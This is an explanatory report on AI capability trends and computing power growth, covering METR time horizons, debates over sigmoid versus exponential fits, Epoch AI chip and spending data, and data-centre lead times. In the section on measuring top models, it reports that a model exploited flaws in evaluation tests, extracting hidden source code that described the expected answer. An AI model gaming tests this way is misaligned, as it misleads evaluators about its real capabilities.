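AI capabilities on programming and other tasks that a computer can check were still growing exponentially in November 2026, and faster than before 2024. The main evidence comes from METR, a research nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. In February 2026, three researchers argued that growth on this measure might already have passed its inflection point. Newer models have since far exceeded the ceiling implied by the researchers' simplest curve, but METR can no longer measure the best models precisely. Models do worse on work that requires judgment, and there is too little data to establish a trend for such work.

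### How METR measures the time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts every task about six times, and a program scores the results. For each model, METR fits the curve

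ln(p / (1 − p)) = β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is one half. This is a logistic curve, but it relates success to task length rather than to the calendar, so it doesn't imply that progress will level off.

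A model with a two-hour horizon may still fail at work that a person can do in two hours. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

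METR finds the trend by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth since 2024. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and gave the following figures.

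| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Some of the speedup came from changing the tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The change in tasks alone made the estimated trend since 2023 about 20% faster.

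The time-horizon scale could also exaggerate the speedup. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through this range in 2024, but growth stayed fast afterwards. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025, and the best models of autumn 2026 reached about 40 hours, a doubling every three and a half months.

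### The argument for a sigmoid

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a sigmoid is about as plausible as an exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. The article also appeared as a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML.

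They also proposed a model with two sources of progress. Base ability comes from larger models and more data. Reasoning ability comes from training models to work through a problem step by step before answering, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024. The time horizon is then

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

where d is the release date, b and r are logistic curves for base and reasoning ability, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For models without reasoning, the bracket equals 1. The fit put the inflection point of base ability in November 2024 and that of reasoning in June 2026. On this account, reasoning kept growth going after base ability had begun to level off, and growth will end unless another breakthrough of similar size follows. Scott Alexander asks anyone who predicts a bend in AI progress to name a mechanism, and this is one.

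Ge and colleagues support the model with a theorem about the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially until the first inflection point, then more slowly as each curve levels off, and becomes nearly flat after the last inflection point. If four curves each start with a growth rate of 1 a year, the product grows at a rate of about 4, then 3, 2, 1 and finally 0.

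The theorem assumes a fixed number of curves, each standing for one technology, so it can't help predict whether researchers will find another technology. It also implies that the growth rate only falls, but METR's time horizon grew faster after 2024. The fitted model allows for a speedup because its reasoning term takes effect with the first reasoning models. Another new technique could also speed up growth.

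### Problems with the fit

The simple sigmoid depends mostly on the newest models, because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising the squared error in raw time. Suppose a curve misses GPT-5.1 Codex Max's horizon of 173 minutes by 10%, and GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes by a factor of two. The errors are 17 minutes and about five minutes, and the first counts ten times as much once squared. METR minimises the squared error in the logarithm of time, where the GPT-4 error would count about 50 times as much as the GPT-5.1 Codex Max error.

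Fitting the logarithm of the horizon suits these data better than fitting raw time, because the uncertainty in a horizon grows with its size. GPT-4's horizon is 3.5 minutes on the newer tasks and Claude Opus 4.5's is 320 minutes, and METR's 95% interval for each extends about a factor of two either way. A fit in raw time gives a ten-minute error the same weight for both models.

Ge and colleagues' curves also have more parameters (three for the simple sigmoid and six for the product) than METR's line, which has two. They judged each model on the same data they had used to fit it. The simple sigmoid's mean squared error in raw time was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but METR never tried to minimise that error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons aren't fair. They write that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast,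 and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

The paper's modest conclusion is sound. METR's straight line fits the logarithms of the horizons very well, with an R² of 0.98, but early data from a sigmoid could fit just as well. METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. The first is that growth shows no sign of slowing, but that is little evidence of when it will slow. The second is that small changes in the data would produce wildly different ceilings, which is a good reason not to trust any fitted ceiling. The June 2025 inflection point is also weak evidence, since fitted inflection points tend to fall near the present whatever the true curve.

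### What later models showed

A logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point. Models released around June 2025 had horizons of about 100 minutes on METR's original tasks, so the simple sigmoid implies a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours. In December 2025, seven weeks before the article appeared, METR published an estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. That estimate was very uncertain, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, entirely above the sigmoid's ceiling.

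METR's latest results, published in November 2026, cover longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The table compares this with the forecasts from earlier trends for September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The exponential forecasts start from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025.

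| Forecast for September 2026 | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Simple sigmoid | Up to about 3.5 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days | 16 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 27 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 57 hours |
| Reported for GPT-6 Astra | About 40 hours |

The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks, but no plausible correction would reduce 40 hours to three and a half. Ge and colleagues' product of two sigmoids stayed close to METR's seven-month doubling trend until July 2026 and then fell below it, so its forecast was also too low. Even forecasters who expected growth to continue underestimated it. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than about 40.

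These results are strong evidence against a slowdown in 2025. They are weaker evidence against the idea that gains from reasoning will eventually run out, because a sigmoid with a later inflection point and a higher ceiling would still fit the data.

### Why the best models are hard to measure

To estimate a time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Suppose a model solves 24 of 30 tasks that each take a person eight hours, and β is 0.6. The formula gives a horizon of about 40 hours. Solving three fewer tasks would lower the estimate to 21 hours, and solving three more would raise it to 101. A few lucky or unlucky results can roughly halve or more than double the estimate.

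The January 2026 set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for just five of them, with estimates for the rest. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update includes much longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates too.

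Cheating also makes AI capabilities harder to measure. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. If METR overestimated how long every task takes humans by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, so the line on the logarithmic chart would sit too high but still have the right slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested several sources of error in the human times. One of these errors could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed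 by less than 10% in every test. At the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in only about four months. An error that grew with task length would be more serious. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

### Testing curves on unseen data

A better way to compare growth curves is to test how well they predict data they weren't fitted to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves this way on four measures of AI ability: METR's time horizon, Epoch's own index of many tests, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on later models, then added one more observation and repeated this. They mainly compared errors in predictions up to six months ahead.

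In Epoch's study, three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. The best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. On average, reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Because Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, the steeper line means that the time horizon grew exponentially at a new, higher rate. Several curves with continuing acceleration forecast nearly as well, so the study couldn't determine the growth rate.

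WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no external tools, and companies haven't focused their recent training on working under those limits. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change with confidence. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so it is easy to train models by rewarding correct ones.

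Epoch's study corrects one weakness of Ge and colleagues' analysis, but it doesn't directly test their hypothesis because none of the eight curves was logistic. Epoch looked for a past speedup, whereas Ge and colleagues asked whether the gains would run out. Both teams attribute the recent growth to reasoning.

### Why test scores always look like sigmoids

Most AI tests report the share of questions a model answers correctly, which can't exceed 100%. Progress on such a test must therefore level off even if ability keeps growing. A common formula for the expected score is

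p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the difficulty of the questions. If ability rises by the same amount each year, the score follows a logistic curve. The table compares this with a case in which ability rises faster every year.

| Year | Score with steady progress | Score with accelerating progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 27% | 14% |
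| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 73% | 90% |
| 8 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

In the accelerating case, the score gains 76 percentage points between years 4 and 6 but only ten between years 6 and 8, even though ability is growing faster than ever. A score that flattens near 100% therefore can't show that AI progress is slowing. A score that levels off well below 100% is more informative, but wrong or impossible questions can also cause a plateau there.

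According to Epoch AI, the best recorded score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% in late 2024 to 41% at the end of 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, so neither leaves much room to measure further improvement. But *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes a newer test of professional work on which the best model scored just 12%. Leading models can therefore be near the top of the S-curve on one test and near the bottom on another.

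A known maximum makes scores easier to forecast. The median forecaster in Epoch's survey expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, which was almost exactly right, and was within 13 percentage points on two of the other three percentage-based tests. The same forecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30 billion. Revenue has no fixed maximum, and it was growing almost fivefold a year.

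### Work that computers can't check

Models do much worse at work that requires judgment. For its November update, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas every model a year earlier was clearly below it. That is some progress, but a few tasks with such coarse ratings can't show whether it is exponential.

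*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried the newest models on its own staff's work. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of test results.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real work tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the figure from Google's. A model with a 40-hour horizon on that chart may therefore be unable to replace an employee for a week.

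A lower level doesn't by itself mean slower growth. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would be a delay of about 18 months. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October 2026. If that continues, the gap will keep widening. But four months at one company is too little data to establish a long-run growth rate, particularly if employees give better models harder work.

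### Could growth become faster than exponential?

If better AI speeds up AI research, the growth rate rises with ability, and growth becomes hyperbolic for as long as this feedback lasts. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributed most of the speedup to AI doing research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR separated AI's contribution from other causes.

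Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve about two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Algorithmic research needs both labour and computer experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays the same, research output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers have to work four to nine times as fast.

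Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, 12. The calculation is rough, but it shows why a single speedup needn't lead to hyperbolic growth. As improvements become harder to find, AI has to speed up researchers more and more just to maintain the current pace. If the speedup stayed at ten times, progress would slow again unless training compute grew faster.

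## How fast is AI computing power growing, and what could slow it?

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. It grew about sixfold in 2023, and there is no firm evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024. Money is the most likely limit over the next few years, because AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year and can't keep growing by 70% annually for long. Training runs are also nearing their practical maximum length, and larger projects take longer to build.

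### The trend that OpenAI found in 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the training compute of the largest AI models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. Compute rose 300,000-fold from the image-recognition network AlexNet to the Go program AlphaGo Zero. The analysis behind this figure, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, also covers 1959 to 2012, when compute doubled about every two years. Growth sped up mainly because researchers learned to train on many chips at once and companies were willing to pay for them.

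OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years. Absolute limits seemed far away because the hardware for the largest training runs cost less than $10 million, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. But at tenfold growth a year, a $5 million cost reaches $1 trillion in 5.3 years. If chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, as they have recently, the cost still reaches $1 trillion in less than six and a half years.

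In 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calculated that if training compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, training the largest model would cost more than the GDP of the United States by 2026. They concluded that the trend had at most a few years left and might already have slowed.

Growth had slowed by 2020. GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, only twice as many as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. On the 2018 trend, it would have taken more than 500 times as many as AlphaGo Zero. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. On the 2018 trend, it would have taken roughly 50,000 times as many.

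Training compute kept growing exponentially, as OpenAI predicted, but at a lower rate. Lohn and Musser were right that budgets couldn't support the old pace. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold.

### Five measures of computing power

"AI computing power" can mean any of several quantities. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) and related Epoch publications. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

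| Measure | Recent level | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5 × 10²⁶ operations (largest known) | 5-fold since 2020 |
| Chips sold per quarter | 3.9 million H100-equivalents (third quarter of 2025) | 2.5-fold since 2024 |
| All chips sold to date | 20 million H100-equivalents (end of 2025) | 2.6-fold in the latest year |
| Largest single data centre | 1.5 million H100-equivalents | 3.3-fold since August 2024 |
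| Capacity to run AI agents | – | 4.6-fold in the latest year |

The second row is a flow, and the third is the stock it adds to. The stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and its growth has since eased to 2.6-fold. The flow's growth had already dropped from sixfold to 2.5-fold, so the stock's growth was bound to fall towards the same rate even without a new slowdown in sales.

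Sales overstate the computing power in use because chips take time to install. About 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100-equivalents from each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which is only a rough guide to its speed on real work. The totals also include chips that owners have since retired, but those make little difference while the stock is growing this fast.

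The choice of measure matters a lot. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity to run agents grew nearly twice as much as peak computing power, largely because newer chips handle this work better than their peak speeds suggest. The growth estimate for the largest data centre is the least certain. Epoch AI based it on only ten observations, and when the researchers varied these within their likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold.

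### Two estimates of chip sales

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that chip sales were growing 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Its October estimate was 2.5-fold. The January figure averages growth since 2022, so it includes the 2023 surge that followed ChatGPT's release, whereas the October figure starts in 2024. One year of sixfold growth and two years of 2.5-fold growth multiply sales 37.5 times, about as much as three years of 3.3-fold growth.

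Growth in quarterly sales also slowed. Combined sales by Nvidia and Google rose from about 117,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2023 to 693,000 a year later, an almost sixfold increase. Over the next year and a half, sales by all the companies Epoch tracks grew from 0.9 million to 3.9 million, or 2.6-fold a year.

Epoch AI found some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between two generations of chips, because Nvidia hadn't yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips when the data ended in July 2026. By contrast, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second.

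The surge of 2023 looks like the exception. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the installed computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, close to the current rate for the whole industry.

### Three sources of growth in training compute

A company can use more training compute by buying more chips, buying better ones or training for longer. Epoch's estimates for the last two are 1.49-fold and 1.4-fold a year, so spending on the chips used in a run must account for the rest:

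5 ≈ 2.4 × 1.49 × 1.4

*Slowdown After 2028* compares the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with one planned for 2026 and finds a 160-fold rise in computing speed, or about 3.55-fold a year. This is close to the 3.6-fold a year found by multiplying the first two factors. The next table shows how training compute would grow if some of the factors stopped rising.

| What still grows | Growth per year | Doubling time |
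|---|---|---|
| Spending, chip performance per dollar and length of run | 5-fold | 5 months |
| Spending and chip performance per dollar | 3.6-fold | 6.5 months |
| Chip performance per dollar only | 1.49-fold | 21 months |

The length of training runs will probably stop growing first. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense and that leading models will reach this limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. The reason is that a company can't easily switch to better chips and methods halfway through. If it has to finish by a fixed date and starts D years earlier, the effective amount of training is proportional to

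D · e^(−gD)

where g is the continuous rate at which the available chips, budgets and methods improve. This is largest when D = 1/g. A limit of nine months corresponds to 3.8-fold improvement a year. If improvement were fivefold, the best length would drop to seven and a half months, so faster progress elsewhere makes long runs less worthwhile. Companies can still make up for the lost growth by using more chips, but this costs more.

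Chip performance per dollar could keep rising for longer. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was uneven, at about 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as powerful. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in roughly nine years, which is also 49% a year.

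If transistors stop shrinking around 2030, as Constantin expects, this source of growth will become harder to sustain. Buyers could still gain by paying less for each chip. Google's TPU v6e delivers about two and a half times as much computing power per dollar as the GB300, partly because Google pays its suppliers less than Nvidia charges its customers. But switching to cheaper suppliers helps only once, and at 49% growth a year, that gain equals little more than two years of progress.

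### How long can spending keep growing?

Chip sales have grown mostly because companies spend more. In 2025 dollars, quarterly spending on the chips that Epoch tracks rose from $22 billion at the start of 2024 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, about 75% a year. Investment by the largest cloud companies, which includes buildings and power equipment, has grown by about 70% a year. Better chips and a 70% annual rise in spending are together enough to explain the 2.5-fold growth in sales.

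Total AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it grew 70% a year, it would exceed $8 trillion by 2030, and few economies could spare their share of that without the kind of growth that AI's strongest supporters predict. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that combined investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. To keep increasing their investment after that, they need to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. They can do this for years, but only while lenders expect high returns.

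Revenue growth is the best reason to expect investors to keep paying. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. The company spent almost $10 billion on computing power and other infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its revenue can't keep tripling every quarter, because that would be 80-fold growth a year. And $45 billion is less than 5% of the industry's yearly investment. That comparison exaggerates the gap, since data centres last for years and serve many other customers, but the investment still depends heavily on revenue that companies haven't earned yet.

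The leading AI companies' computing power has grown faster than the chip industry's output because they have taken a larger share of that output. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or about fourfold a year. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation.

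AI companies' share of total computing power can't exceed 100%, so companies growing faster than the total must eventually slow down, even if chip sales don't. In Epoch's example, two companies together start with 20% of the total and quadruple their computing power each year while the total triples. They reach about 80% within five years. If the total grows only 2.6-fold a year, they reach that share in just over three years. For them to keep quadrupling after that, Epoch calculates that AI investment would have to more than double each year. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

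Factory capacity also limits growth, however much money buyers have. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, factories made enough processors in 2025, but high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processors into one unit, were bottlenecks. In 2026 the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30%. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* forecast shortages if demand kept growing at its current pace, especially for AI agents, which work through long texts. Rising prices show that demand was still strong, so supply was limiting growth more than saturation was at that point.

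### Why larger projects may slow growth

In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued that growth in AI computing power would slow even if investors stayed optimistic, because larger investments depend on things that take longer to build. They define the lead time as the period between planning a project and deploying the resulting AI model.

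| Main constraint | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

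Lead times grow by about a year for each tenfold increase in investment. Because returns are uncertain, investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They would probably fund a smaller one, wait to see whether it earns money, and then decide on the next. Longer lead times delay each of those decisions.

OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing hardware in 2025, and this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion after 5.3 years, in late 2030. Edelman and Ho estimate that longer lead times would delay this until around 2035. If each tenfold step added a single year, the delay would be less than two years. But they assume that the delays accumulate, because every later investment also takes longer. A simple formula gives nearly the same dates:

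T = t + 0.17 · a · t²

Here t is how many years the growth would take at the old pace, a is the extra lead time in years for each tenfold increase, and T is how long the growth takes with the delays.

| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Years needed | Date of the trillion-dollar cluster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | Late 2030 |
| 4 months | 7.0 | Mid-2032 |
| 8 months | 8.6 | Early 2034 |
| 1 year | 10.2 | Late 2035 |

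The article gives inconsistent estimates of the size of the effect. Its main estimate is a year per tenfold increase, but a later passage says the figure could be "4 months instead of 8 months". Using four months instead of a year changes the date by more than three years.

With a one-year delay, growth would slow from 2.2-fold to about 1.5-fold a year after the first tenfold increase, and it would keep slowing. In this kind of slowdown, the quantity never levels off, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Fitting a logistic curve would therefore give a ceiling that doesn't exist.

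Edelman and Ho also list ways they could be wrong. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, although such projects typically take up to two years. Companies could start on permits before they have the money, governments could speed up construction, and better tests of AI's economic value could let investors decide sooner. They still expect growth in a company's total computing power to slow, though training compute could keep growing fivefold for another year or two if companies used a larger share of their chips for training.

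### What companies have built since

So far companies have built faster than Edelman and Ho projected. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, whereas their projection started from 2.2-fold growth. The largest data centre had about 300,000 H100-equivalents in summer 2025, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 1.5 million by November 2026. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch now expects it to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

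The estimates of construction times have been more accurate, since a gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. In June 2026 Epoch expected no data centre to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. If the computing power of the largest data centre kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 5 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, so Hyperion would arrive three or four months behind the trend, which is well within the trend's uncertainty.

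This is still a weak test of the lead-time argument. Even with a year's delay for each tenfold increase, the formula gives a twofold rise in the first year instead of 2.2-fold, and a difference that small is easy to miss. Companies had also planned most of the 2026 data centres before the article appeared. A much stronger test will come around 2028 to 2030, when further growth may require new chip factories.

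### The case for growth until 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 paper *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concluded that physical limits would probably still allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of the decade. That is as large a step up from GPT-4 as GPT-4 was from GPT-2. Electricity would be the first limit, followed by the capacity to manufacture chips. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 2029. At 3.6-fold a year, it would do so in early 2030.

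Moving data between chips is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* found that with the technology of the time, chips would spend much more time waiting for data in training runs larger than about 10²⁸ operations. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ efficiently would therefore require faster connections between chips or training methods that exchange less data.

Epoch's dashboard still lists the main trends as likely to continue through 2030, yet in a May 2026 article Epoch calls the growth of computing power unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon". The claims differ partly because the 2024 study covered what companies could physically build if they were willing to pay, whereas the 2026 article covered how long they could keep increasing their spending. Growth has to be affordable as well as physically possible, so the later article is the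 better guide to what will happen. It doesn't predict a sudden halt, because even if investment stayed constant, companies would keep adding chips and the chips would keep getting better.

### Smaller training runs than outsiders assumed

Information Anthropic released in December 2026 casts doubt on the recent trend in training compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that the company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said people often overestimate the computing power behind its models.

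If training compute had grown fivefold in the year after Grok 4, the largest runs would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations by mid-2026, more than 25 times as many as most of that year's Claude models. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's figure for those models includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, so the gap isn't simply due to leaving that stage out. One reply there notes that "most" allows for the possibility that the largest models, such as Claude Fable, used more.

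Epoch has little data on the training compute of private models after early 2025. The fivefold trend is well supported up to then but uncertain for 2026, so chip sales are now a more reliable measure of growth. Anthropic's figure isn't evidence that the company ran out of chips, because 1.5 million H100-equivalents running at 30% of their peak speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 31 hours.

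A shortage of computing power could slow AI progress even if final training runs stay small, because companies also use it for research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments and other work rather than the final training runs of released models. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed most to recent progress, but also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

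*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how much a slowdown in the growth of computing power could delay AI progress. In its model, investment in computing power also drives improvements in algorithms, so the length of tasks AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth of computing power. Using OpenAI's own projections of its computing power, the model predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

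Recent data don't fit strict proportionality. The doubling time of METR's time horizon fell from about seven months to less than four, while growth in chip sales slowed. OpenAI and Anthropic expanded faster than the industry, which explains some of this, but they were already growing roughly fourfold a year before the latest speedup. A seven-year delay is probably too long, though the direction of the effect is plausible.

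### The installed stock in 2030

To compare the effect of a slowdown with that of an error in today's count, the table projects the stock of AI computing power under four scenarios, in millions of H100-equivalents. All four start with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and assume 2.5-fold growth in 2026, to 50 million. In the second column, the stock grows 2.5-fold every year. In the third, growth declines steadily, from 2.2-fold in 2027 to 1.3-fold in 2030. The last two columns assume that spending or chip sales stay at their 2026 level.

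| End of year | Constant growth | Declining growth | Constant spending, better chips | Constant sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2027 | 125 | 110 | 95 | 80 |
| 2028 | 313 | 209 | 161 | 110 |
| 2029 | 781 | 334 | 260 | 140 |
| 2030 | 1,953 | 435 | 408 | 170 |

Even if chip sales stopped growing, the stock of AI computing power would more than triple by 2030. If spending stayed constant but each dollar bought 49% more computing power every year, the stock would grow eightfold, close to the total if growth declines. Growing 2.5-fold every year would require almost eight times as much spending in 2030 as in 2026, so that rate is close to an upper limit unless chips improve faster or AI greatly enlarges the economy.

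Suppose the stock at the end of 2026 is actually 25 million or 100 million. Epoch's intervals for chip sales are narrower than this range, but installation adds further uncertainty. The stocks projected under constant and declining growth rates differ by only 14% in 2027 and 50% in 2028, so through 2028 a twofold error in the starting level matters more than the slowdown. The slowdown matters slightly more by 2029, and in 2030 it makes a 4.5-fold difference.

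An error in the starting level also has different effects in the two cases. With constant growth, the stock reaches 400 million chips in spring 2029, or nine months later if it starts at half the size. With declining growth, it reaches 400 million in autumn 2030. If it starts at half the size, it is only 217 million at the end of that year, and it never reaches 400 million if growth then stops.

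## When does the growth rate decide how much energy AI will use?

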